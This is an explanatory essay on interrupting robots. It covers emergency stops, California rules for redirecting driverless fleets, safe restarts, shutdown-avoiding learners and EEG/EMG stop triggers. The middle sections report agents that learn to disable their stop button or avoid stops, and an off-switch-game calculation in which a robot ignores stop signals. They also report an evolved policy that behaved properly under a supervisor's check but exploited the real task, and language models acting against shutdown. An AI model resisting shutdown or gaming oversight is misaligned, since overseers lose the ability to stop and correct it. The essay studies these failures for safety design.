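In *SwitchVLA* (2025), Wang and colleagues report training the policy itself to continue, roll back or advance, depending on the phase of the task and whether the robot is touching something. Their tests counted both dropped objects and unexpected halts as failures. For a designer of interrupts, these outcomes are very different, because halting is usually safer. A success rate alone does not show how many of the failures could have hurt someone.

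A policy that follows nine out of ten new instructions is useful for changing a robot's task, but it is not reliable enough for emergency stops.

### When the emergency services redirect driverless cars

Some re-routing orders come from outside the company that runs the robots. The San Francisco Fire Department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. California now lets emergency officials order a whole fleet out of an area.

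The order is an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw and in force since 1 July 2026, gives the manufacturer two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It sets no deadline for the cars themselves to leave. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers more than 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could enter the area before the instruction reaches it.

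If a car is already blocking a fire engine, an official would do better to call the telephone line that the same law requires. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the official move it.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the duty more strictly. Cars inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and a company that violates these rules can have its permit restricted or suspended. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that from July 2028, companies will also face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

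Unlike an emergency stop, the order can expire on its own, because under the adopted definition the message sets an initial duration, which an official can extend. An earlier draft of the rules, shown in a marked-up text from California DMV (2026), would have banned driverless cars from the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The department changed this after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. With the change, a street won't stay closed to the cars because somebody forgot to reopen it, but they may return during a fire that outlasts the estimate if nobody extends the order. A reminder to the official shortly before the order expires would reduce that risk.

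The rule to stay still after a collision should override an order to leave the zone, because a car that moves after hitting someone could repeat the Cruise accident of 2023.

Regulators can also re-route a fleet indefinitely. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents, describing them as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines that term as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits for an investigation to finish. To comply, a company has to change the map its cars use for planning. Cars already on a freeway should leave at the next exit, because stopping on the freeway would be dangerous.

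### Rules for a safe restart

Restarting a robot after an emergency stop takes three separate actions: releasing the button, pressing reset, and giving a start command. Releasing the button must not move the robot, because a person may release it only to check whether it was stuck. Pressing reset must not move the robot either, because the person may only want to clear an error message.

The person who presses reset has to see the whole danger zone, so ISO 13849-1 requires the reset button to be outside the zone, with a good view of it. If a machine hides part of the zone, one solution is to add a second button there. A worker checks the hidden part, presses the second button, then walks out and presses the outer button within a set time. A mobile robot has no fixed danger zone, so the person should walk around the robot and look along its path before resetting it.

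A reset button can also jam with its contact closed. The controls might then register a permanent reset and clear the next stop as soon as it occurs. Many controllers prevent this by accepting a reset only when the button is pressed and then released.

Commands issued before the interrupt also have to expire. A time limit on each command is useful but insufficient, because after a quick reset a recent command could still be within its limit. The counter described above is stricter because it invalidates every command from before the interrupt, including delayed network messages and spoken instructions still waiting for the speech recogniser.

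Restarting a timed movement needs extra care. Suppose an arm is one second into a four-second path when someone stops it for half a minute. If the path's clock keeps running during the stop, the controller's target on restart will be the end of the path. The arm may then take the shortest way there as fast as its motors allow, perhaps through a shelf that the path was meant to avoid. Before the motors regain power, the software should set the target position to the arm's measured position, and only then plan a new path.

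### How a stale plan can hit someone

This example is invented, but each part of it could occur with the designs described above. A robot arm is loading boxes onto an open shelf at 0.5 m/s. Its learned policy outputs steps in blocks of 50, and the arm carries out 50 steps a second, so each step moves the gripper one centimetre. The policy takes a new image halfway through each block and needs 76 milliseconds to compute the next block.

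A worker presses stop after ten steps because a box looks crooked. The controller cuts the power but leaves the other 40 steps in the queue. While the arm is stopped, a colleague behind the shelf reaches through to straighten the box, putting her hand 20 centimetres in front of the gripper. The worker, who cannot see her, releases the button and presses reset and then start, and the arm resumes the 40 queued steps.

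| Time after the restart | Distance moved | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 cm | The arm begins the 11th step |
| 0.30 s | 15 cm | The camera takes a new image |
| 0.38 s | 19 cm | The new block arrives and the arm begins to brake |
| 0.40 s | 20 cm | The gripper hits the hand |

The table leaves out the brief time the arm takes to get up to speed, and it assumes that the policy recognises the hand and reacts perfectly. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the arm needs about six centimetres to stop but has little more than one, so it hits the hand at about 0.45 m/s.

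Emptying the queue when the robot stopped would have forced the policy to take a new image before the arm moved. That is the easiest fix, but it still relies on the policy to respond to the hand, and the "remain still" experiment gives little reason to trust that it would. Placing the reset button where the worker could see behind the shelf would have let him notice his colleague. A sensor that triggers a protective stop when a hand enters the shelf would have kept the arm still even if he had not looked.

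The robot could also restart slowly. At 0.1 m/s, the gripper would take two seconds to reach the colleague's hand, which may be long enough for her to pull it away. A light or sound a second or two before the first movement would give her more warning.

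## Keeping a learning robot from working against its stop signal

A robot that learns from reward can learn to avoid its own stop signal without being programmed to. In *reinforcement learning*, the software tries actions, receives a number called the reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. A stop in the middle of a delivery prevents the robot from earning the reward for finishing it, so the robot learns to take the actions that led to the stop less often.

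A robot that loses time because it is stopped whenever it drives too close to someone may learn to keep its distance. But it can earn the same reward by driving where its scanners detect people less often, or by disabling its stop button.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated robot that earned reward by staying on one cell of a grid. When an operator used a stop button during training, the robot eventually learned to walk to the button, disable it and return. Even with this detour, it earned a total reward of 9,945, only slightly below the theoretical maximum.

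A robot can also learn to seek interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that if a shutdown gives zero reward, a robot that expects to lose reward by continuing does better by getting itself switched off. For example, a robot penalized for every second of a difficult job might learn to provoke a stop. The designer wants a robot that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

### Safe interruptibility

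Orseau and Armstrong formally defined this aim in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job therefore earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

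Their solution treats a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of the task. During a stop, a fixed rule such as "brake" determines the robot's actions. The learning method is *safely interruptible* if the policy it learns still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, whatever triggers the stops and whatever the robot does during them. In effect, the robot learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

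The definition describes the end of a long training process. Early on, stops may still bias what the robot does.

### A robot that gets stopped on one of two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a corridor or take a longer route. A delivery earns a reward of 10 through the corridor and 8 by the longer route. In the corridor, the robot can drive on or stand still, and standing still ends the trip with a reward of 0. After the robot has learned these values, a person starts pressing stop every time it enters the corridor.

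Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently. Both store an estimated value for each action in each situation, and after every step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × target.

In this example, the learning rate *α* is 0.1. The target is the immediate reward plus the value of the next action, leaving out the discount that normally makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot took it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot took.

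Entering the corridor earns no reward in itself. After a stop, Q-learning still uses the value of "drive on", which is 10, so its estimate for the short route stays at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. Sarsa uses the value of "stand still", which is 0, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

| Trips stopped so far | Short route, Q-learning | Short route, Sarsa | Route Sarsa prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
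| 0 | 10 | 10 | Short |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Short |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | Short |
| 3 | 10 | 7.29 | Long |

After three stops, the Sarsa robot switches to the long route, where nobody stops it. It has no concept of a button and switches because the corridor now yields less reward than it used to.

Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, so it learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including the stops. Q-learning is *off-policy* and can learn the best behaviour while the robot does something else. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the number of situations is finite and the robot keeps trying every action in each of them. They also proved that standard Sarsa is not. Their corrected version, Safe-Sarsa, changes one term. It calculates the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when a stop has forced a different one. In the corridor that action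 is nearly always "drive on", so the estimate stays close to 10.

For their proof, Orseau and Armstrong let the robot ignore some presses while it learns, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. If the stop worked every time from the first day of training, the robot would never drive on in the corridor and could not find out that doing so is worth 10. The rules for emergency stops do not allow a robot to ignore presses, so the designer has to obtain the missing experience elsewhere, for instance in simulation or from trips on which nobody presses the button.

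### What a robot loses by ignoring its stops

A robot that learns nothing from its stops will also repeat the behaviour that caused them. If the person presses stop because children play in the corridor, the Q-learning robot will keep driving in, and someone will have to stop it each time. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward for the task. In this case the reward is wrong, and the designer should correct it or remove the corridor from the robot's map.

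Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a related problem in two small simulated worlds. In one, the robot could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later movements random.

| Learning method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
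| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the robot's own choice of action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method did well in both worlds. A stop and a drunken stumble both replace the action that the policy chose, so a method that ignores one also ignores the other. For a real robot, the equivalent of the whisky might be a shortcut over rubble that damages a wheel. The designer can sometimes separate the two cases by recording damage as a change in the world and a stop as a change to the robot's action, so that the robot learns from the damage but not from the stop.

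Whether a learning algorithm works against the stop switch depends on whether its update includes the forced action. This is often simplified to a difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, but the version of Sarsa in the second row of the table is on-policy and still left the switch alone.

Many robots learn by methods that the 2016 proofs do not cover. Policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train walking robots in simulation, adjust the policy directly towards higher reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists them as not safely interruptible in their standard form, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be easily fixed. The most worrying result in Langlois and Everitt's tests came from an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps those that earn the most reward. A supervisor first ran each policy in a simulation and aborted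 the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a bias of its own. If people press stop mainly when the corridor is crowded, the remaining trips will make it look emptier than it is. *Enter the Matrix* proposes feeding the learner simulated sensor data during a stop, so that its experience continues as if nobody had pressed the button. A physical robot would then need to recover its true position before it moved again.

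The simplest precaution is to turn off learning before deploying the robot. A fixed policy cannot change in response to stops in the field, although it may already have learned to avoid them in training. If the manufacturer later retrains the policy on records from its fleet, the policy could again learn to avoid stops.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected value would leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

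Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- switching off: 0
- waiting for a person who never errs: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot benefits from a working off switch, so it has no incentive to disable the switch. If the robot were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

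Now suppose the person's signal is wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Error rate of the signal | Value of waiting | Best choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|
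| 0 | 9 | Wait |
| 5% | 8.45 | Wait |
| 10% | 7.9 | Wait |
| 20% | 6.8 | Act at once |
| 30% | 5.7 | Act at once |

At an error rate of 20%, the robot would choose to carry on even after receiving a stop signal. About 69% of such signals would be false alarms, so the robot would still calculate an average gain of about 0.8 from continuing.

The limit also falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of a good action at 0.99 instead of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only if the error rate is below about 2%. By this logic, a more confident robot needs a more accurate stop signal before it has a reason to obey. The measured error rates of a decoder that reads brain signals may well be above that limit.

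The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of human error. But a fixed rate is a reasonable first model of a decoder, which can misread a signal no matter how much is at stake.

### Why obedience should not depend on the robot's estimate

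A robot should arguably be allowed to weigh the stop signal instead of always obeying it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw for a robot to treat a shutdown as evidence about what the person wants.

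In an emergency stop, it is a bug for the robot to act without waiting for a person whenever it calculates that acting is better. The calculation is correct only if the robot's numbers are, and people press the button when something may be wrong with the robot. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and a fault has reduced the probability of a good action to 0.5, but the robot still estimates it at 0.9. The robot will act at once, which is now worth −5 on average, although waiting would have been worth +2.

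*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a similar failure, in which a programming error gives the robot the wrong sign in its reward function one time in ten. Half of the faulty robots cause a loss of 50 whatever the person orders, and adding a shutdown command does not help because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore it. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person could achieve an average result of +0.9, whereas every strategy had previously led to an average loss. He argues that safety should depend on something like one small verified module rather than on the robot's whole model of human preferences being correct.

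This matches the engineering practice of giving the stop its own circuit. The designer's limit on what a noisy signal can request should likewise hold regardless of what the robot calculates. For example, the toddler's car could have a button that makes it pull over, which would do little harm if the child pressed it for fun.

The off-switch game has other weaknesses as a guide to design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the game's result depends on the robot already trying to serve the person, and getting a robot to do so is a difficult unsolved problem. The game also assumes that waiting for the person's answer doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example, waiting for a perfect supervisor gains 2, so a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 2 would remove the incentive to wait.

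The person may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, and only the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code scores +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code scores −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best strategy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even when the user is perfectly rational. The paper also describes cases in which giving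 the user more information makes the assistant defer less.

One approach is to rank obedience above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate goals and formally defines when the off switch still works. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the ranking is strict and does not require the robot to be uncertain about what people want. This is closer to how engineers treat an emergency stop, but a learned system could still represent the goals wrongly.

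Other remedies reduce performance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a method that trains simulated agents to have no preference between short and long runs. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, which gives the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary learner presses the button, but a fully neutral one presses it only half the time. A robot with the same neutrality might not recharge its battery.

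In recent tests, some leading language models acted against shutdown in some situations, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

### What a stop circuit outside the model's reach can settle

With a separate stop circuit, pressing the button cuts power to the motors, whatever value the learned policy assigns to continuing. This holds only if the policy cannot change the safety controller's settings. MiR's robots, for example, mute their scanners' protective fields to approach certain objects. If a learned policy could do the same, it might learn to mute them often, because muted scanners cause fewer stops.

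The stop circuit solves less of this problem for a humanoid, because the robot has to lower itself before it loses power. If a learned policy controls the descent, the stop still depends on that policy.

No circuit can ensure that the trigger occurs. In another of Carey's examples, the robot always obeys a shutdown command but can reach its goal by a path on which nobody can give one. The faulty robot takes that path, and the average result is again a loss. A radio heartbeat blocks one such path, because the robot stops if it drives out of range. It does not prevent a robot from working where its supervisor cannot see it, or from parking with its stop button against a wall.

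Suppose a robot's scanners stop it six times an hour in an open aisle but once an hour in an aisle with blind corners, where the scanners detect people later. If the robot earns reward for fast deliveries, it will learn to prefer the aisle with blind corners, and its record will show fewer stops. The designer can detect this by using a separate sensor, such as a ceiling camera, to count close encounters with people. If stops become rarer but close encounters do not, the robot has learned to avoid triggering the scanners rather than to avoid people.

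## Turning brain and muscle signals into a stop: methods and experiments

A biosignal trigger measures activity in a person's brain, muscles or heart and turns it into an interrupt. Its main part is a decoder, a trained program that sorts short stretches of the signal into classes such as "error" and "no error". In experiments, decoders for brain signals have missed many of the errors that people noticed, and the closest available comparison does not show them to be faster than a hand already holding a switch.

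### Commands, reactions and conditions

A *deliberate command* is a movement a person makes to stop the robot, such as clenching the jaw or tensing a forearm. It works like a button that needs no free hand. The muscle produces a burst of electrical activity much larger than its resting signal, so even a simple program can detect it. The person still has to notice the danger and decide to act.

An EEG cap also picks up muscle signals from a clenched jaw, because some of the chewing muscles lie directly under the electrodes at the temples. A headset advertised as brain-controlled may therefore be responding to muscles. This can be an advantage because the muscle signal is stronger, but people also tense their jaws when they talk, chew or lift something heavy.

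An *involuntary reaction* can stop the robot without the person deciding to stop it. The best-studied example is the error-related potential (ErrP), the brain's response to noticing an error. Another is the activity in the brain and leg muscles as a driver starts to brake. The person still has to notice that something is wrong, so a supervisor who isn't watching the robot produces no ErrP.

Fainting, seizures and stress show that a person may be unable to supervise the robot, not that the robot has done anything wrong. An enabling switch already stops the robot if its operator faints. A sensor that detects these conditions could help where nobody holds a switch, such as when someone wears a robotic exoskeleton.

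| Signal | What it suggests | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw clench or tensed forearm | The person wants the robot to stop | The person's reaction time, plus about 0.1 to 1.1 s for detection |
| ErrP | The person noticed an error | About 0.75 to 0.85 s after the error |
| Braking intention | The person has begun to brake | About 0.13 s before the pedal responds |
| Faint, seizure or stress | The person may be unable to supervise | Several seconds to minutes |

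The last row is a rough estimate. Stress is slow to detect partly because a single heartbeat carries little information. A program that averages the heart rate over 30 seconds uses only about 35 beats, and by then an emergency is usually over. Stress is therefore a better reason to slow a robot for the next few minutes than to stop it mid-movement.

### What an "EEG spike" means

Descriptions of brain-controlled robots sometimes mention a "spike" in the EEG that triggers the stop. To a neurologist, a spike is a sharp wave associated with epilepsy that lasts about 20 to 70 milliseconds and can occur between seizures without the person noticing. Researchers who implant electrodes in the brain also use the word for the firing of a single nerve cell, which scalp electrodes cannot record. Used loosely, the word means any sudden deflection in the signal.

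An ErrP is neither of the first two and a poor example of the third, because it is a small, fairly slow wave. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) measured it in eight able-bodied people in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*. The average signal near the top of the head fell to −5.5 microvolts about 0.18 seconds after the error, then rose to 5.8 microvolts at 0.33 seconds.

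A blink can produce 100 microvolts or more at the forehead. A trigger that stops the robot whenever the signal exceeds 50 microvolts would react to blinks and clenched teeth but never to an ErrP of this size. Lowering the threshold to 5 microvolts would not help, because ordinary background activity would cross it almost constantly.

ErrPs look clear in research papers because the curves are averages over many trials. If the background activity fluctuates by about 10 microvolts, averaging the 72 errors each person experienced in this experiment reduces the fluctuation to 10/√72, or about 1.2 microvolts, so a response of 5 microvolts stands out. A stop has to work on the first error, when the response is only about half as large as the background fluctuation. The decoder therefore has to use the response's shape, timing and position on the scalp as well as its size.

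### How one decoder recognises an error

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, built a system that lets a person correct a robot by noticing its mistakes. The participant sat half a metre from Baxter, an industrial robot made by Rethink Robotics, and a light showed which of two objects Baxter should choose. In the live sessions, Baxter chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right. It moved its arm sideways to show its choice, then either continued or switched to the other object, depending on the EEG decoder's output.

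The decoder worked in seven steps:

1. *Mark the start.* A switch under the arm opened as soon as the arm lifted off the table.
2. *Record.* For the next 800 milliseconds, 48 electrodes each measured the EEG 256 times a second, which gives almost 10,000 readings.
3. *Clean the signal.* A filter kept frequencies between 1 and 80 hertz. The program then subtracted the average of all the electrodes from each one, to remove noise common to them all.
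4. *Select electrodes.* The program kept only the nine in the middle of the head, where the ErrP is strongest and eye and muscle activity interferes less.
5. *Calculate features.* It reduced the nine signals to 199 numbers.
6. *Score.* It combined these numbers into a weighted sum.
7. *Decide.* If the score exceeded a threshold, Baxter switched objects.

The features compare the new recording with two templates, the person's average responses to correct and incorrect choices. The program filters each template into five signals and adds these ten to the nine recorded ones. It then measures how much each of the 19 signals varies and how closely each pair varies together, which gives 19 × 20 / 2 = 190 features. The other nine features, one per electrode, measure how much more the recording resembles the "incorrect" template than the "correct" one.

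Salazar-Gomez and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised

cost = √(0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²).

Sensitivity is the share of errors that the decoder detects, and specificity is the share of correct choices that it leaves alone. Suppose one threshold detects 80% of errors and leaves 50% of correct choices alone, while another detects 50% of errors and leaves 80% of correct choices alone. The formula gives the first a value of about 0.32 and the second about 0.43, and lower is better. The researchers gave sensitivity more weight because a missed error could break a process or injure someone.

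The decision came 10 to 30 milliseconds after the recording window closed, or about 0.81 to 0.83 seconds after the arm began to move. Nearly all of this delay comes from waiting for the brain signal, so a faster computer would hardly shorten it.

The researchers trained the decoder on the participant's first 50 trials and retrained it after each later block. Baxter was wrong in about 30% of trials, so those first 50 contained only about 15 errors, which is very little data for choosing the weights of 199 features.

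### What the 2017 decoder achieved

The live sessions produced usable results from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth who had done the task in a meditative state. The researchers later trained and tested the decoder on recordings of whole sessions, with an average of 190 trials each. It was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% by chance. The decoder did worse in the live sessions because it had fewer trials to learn from.

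Chance here means the accuracy of the same procedure after shuffling the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Without any corrections, Baxter would have reached for the right object in about 70% of trials. With a decoder that is right 64% of the time, it would end up at the wrong object more often than without one. The decoder could still be useful if missing an error is much worse than correcting the robot needlessly, but these results do not show that it improved the sorting.

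When the decoder made a mistake, Baxter did the opposite of what the participant wanted. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues also found that seeing this triggered a second error response in the participant's brain, about twice as large on average as the first.

| What the participant saw | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's first choice | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| Baxter leaving the right object after a false alarm | 86.5% | 58.4% |
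| Baxter continuing to the wrong object after a missed error | 83.5% | 73.2% |
| Either kind of disobedience | 74.0% | 58.2% |

These figures all come from analysis after the sessions. The highest accuracy was for false alarms, where the second response could send Baxter back to the right object. Missed errors matter more for a stop, and the decoder beat chance on those by only about ten percentage points.

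The stronger signal also arrives late. If each response needs an 800-millisecond window, the second decision comes at least 1.6 seconds after the robot's first movement. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 80 centimetres in that time. That delay may be short enough for the robot to put a part in the right box, but it is too long to protect a hand in the robot's path.

### Detecting an error without knowing when it happens

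The switch under Baxter's arm cued the decoder to look for an error. There is no such cue when a robot drifts off course or hits something unexpectedly, so a stop trigger has to analyse the EEG continuously. Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested continuous analysis with 16 people, eight of whom had a spinal cord injury.

Each participant steered a robotic arm towards a target by moving their hand on a table. In nine of every 30 trials, the arm stopped following their hand and rose five centimetres. If the decoder then detected an ErrP, the arm came back down and the participant regained control.

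Every 18 milliseconds, the decoder analysed the latest 450 milliseconds of EEG. It reported an error when two windows in a row exceeded a threshold. The researchers had trained it on data from 15 able-bodied people in an earlier study, so new participants could start without a calibration session. They still adjusted the threshold for each person after each of the first three blocks, and evaluated the decoder only on the five blocks that followed.

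| Result | People with a spinal cord injury | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected within 1.5 s, with no false detection beforehand | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| Errors detected within 1.5 s, ignoring earlier false detections | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Correct trials with no false detection | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| People for whom the decoder beat chance | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The first row is the fairest measure of a stop, because a robot that has stopped on a false detection cannot detect the real error. Correct trials lasted only about two seconds, so false detections in roughly a quarter of them would make continuous work impossible.

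The decoder worked for the 11 people who had a clear ErrP. Four people with a spinal cord injury had no ErrP, and one person in the control group had an unclear one. For three of these five, even a decoder trained on their own recordings did no better than chance. The researchers doubted that the injury was the cause, and suggested that mood, medication and age may also affect the signal.

This is a serious limitation because people who cannot move their arms have the most to gain from a hands-free stop. A designer would have to test each user first and offer another trigger to those without a usable ErrP. Setting the threshold also requires some data from each user. Lopes-Dias and colleagues suggest collecting it in a short session with known errors, like one of their blocks, which contained nine errors and took less than five minutes.

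### The 2023 competition

A competition at the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) tested whether a decoder would still work months after training. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (Kueper, Chari and colleagues, 2024) describes the recordings the teams used. Eight people wore a motorised brace that bent and straightened their right arm. In six of every 30 movements, the brace briefly reversed direction for a quarter of a second. The participants squeezed an air-filled ball in their left hand whenever they felt a reversal.

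The organisers recorded the data in April. In August, the selected teams ran their decoders live on one of the eight people, without knowing when the errors would occur. The winning team, from the Brandenburg University of Technology, describes its decoder in *Advancing passive BCIs* (2024). The decoder fetched new data every 40 milliseconds and analysed the latest 800 milliseconds after the baseline. It averaged each electrode's signal over 80-millisecond blocks and calculated how these averages changed over time. It then used the 150 of these numbers that best separated errors from normal movements.

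On the April recordings, the decoder detected 93.5% of the errors made with the person who later took part in the live test. In August, without recalibration, it detected 12 of 20 errors (60%). The rate also varied within the session, from two of five errors in some sets to four of five in others. The decoder raised a false alarm in two of 120 movements (1.7%).

Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. If each error had the same chance of detection, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The test also covered only one person, who was standing still and looking at a cross on a wall.

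In half of the live test, the participant did not squeeze the ball. The decoder still detected six of ten errors, the same as in the other half. This suggests that the decoder did not depend on the brain's preparation for the squeeze, though ten errors per condition are too few to rule out a considerable difference.

The decoder ignored any window in which the signal swung too widely, because these swings usually come from muscles or moving electrodes. In simulated live tests on the earlier recordings, this filter raised the share of detected errors from 49% to 60%. But in a real emergency, people may flinch, shout or jump back. The filter could then discard the windows that contain the brain's response, and the decoder would miss it.

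It is also unclear how much such a decoder responds to errors and how much to surprise. Kueper and colleagues analysed one person's brain responses in detail, and the clearest signal was a P300, a response to rare events that matter to the person's task. Their later analysis, however, found an ErrP in the group average. A decoder that relies on the P300 might stop the robot when something unusual but harmless happens, such as the arrival of a part the operator has been waiting for.

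### Staged emergencies beside a robot

The errors in these experiments were harmless. Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, staged events closer to a real accident. They recorded 21 people with a mobile EEG during ten assembly tasks with a robot. The robot dropped a workpiece, crushed one on the worktable or simulated a malfunction.

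The EEG patterns were similar in all three emergencies, so a decoder that recognises the common pattern might also detect kinds of emergency it wasn't trained on. This is encouraging because nobody can train a decoder on every possible accident.

Buerkle and colleagues used a wavelet transform, which compares the signal with short waves of different durations to reveal brief bursts. Their program counted the peaks in the result and used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to decide whether an emergency had occurred. They reported high accuracy and compared time windows of different lengths to shorten the detection time. They intended the method to supplement existing safety systems.

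A falling workpiece makes a noise and may startle people, and a startled person's muscles also produce peaks in the EEG. A stop can use peaks from either the brain or the neck muscles, provided that they reliably follow emergencies and that the decoder does not react the same way to a cough or a tool falling on the next bench. A convincing test would therefore include harmless noises and sudden movements as well as staged emergencies.

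An operator absorbed in a difficult assembly step may notice a malfunction later, or not at all. *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, 2024) studied people working physically with a robot under different mental workloads. Factory tests also need to vary workload, because a decoder trained on people waiting for the robot to fail may not work on people who are busy.

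### Detecting a movement before it happens

The strongest evidence that biosignals can save time comes from braking experiments. In a 2011 driving-simulator study, Haufe and colleagues asked 18 people to follow a car that sometimes braked abruptly. Their system, which combined EEG with the electrical activity of a leg muscle, detected emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than one that relied on the pedals. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time. The group later repeated the experiment in a real car on a closed track, with similar results.

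The system gains time because the brain prepares the movement and the leg muscles contract before the foot leaves the accelerator and reaches the brake. The system also used a signal from a leg muscle, so the brain signal alone does not account for the whole 130 milliseconds. A muscle sensor without an EEG cap might provide part of the benefit at much lower cost.

A slow change in the EEG called the readiness potential begins more than a second before a spontaneous movement, but an emergency leaves no time for such a long preparation. People can also cancel a planned movement until about 200 milliseconds before it starts, so an early signal doesn't prove that they will move.

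The same idea could help an operator who is reaching for a stop button. Loughborough University's *Expanding human-robot collaboration in manufacturing* describes promising results from Buerkle's team in detecting an intended arm movement before it begins. To trigger a stop, however, the decoder would also have to tell whether the operator was reaching for the button or for something else, such as a screwdriver, and a hand has far more possible targets than a driver's foot.

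Current research on intended movements often aims to start a robot rather than stop it. *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (Kueper, Chari and Kirchner, 2026) is about detecting when a stroke patient intends to move, so that a robotic device can assist. An ensemble combines the outputs of several decoders, which may reduce the effect of one decoder's mistakes. The same technique could be useful for a stop, but the designer would have to choose the detection threshold again, because a false detection would halt the robot rather than move a patient's arm against their will.

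### Using the brain to alert and the muscles to correct

In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues combined an ErrP decoder with hand gestures. Baxter held a power drill in front of a mock aircraft fuselage and chose one of three targets. If the decoder detected an ErrP, Baxter stopped and asked for help, and the supervisor bent their wrist left or right to select the correct target. The supervisor could also interrupt Baxter with a gesture at any time to correct errors the decoder had missed.

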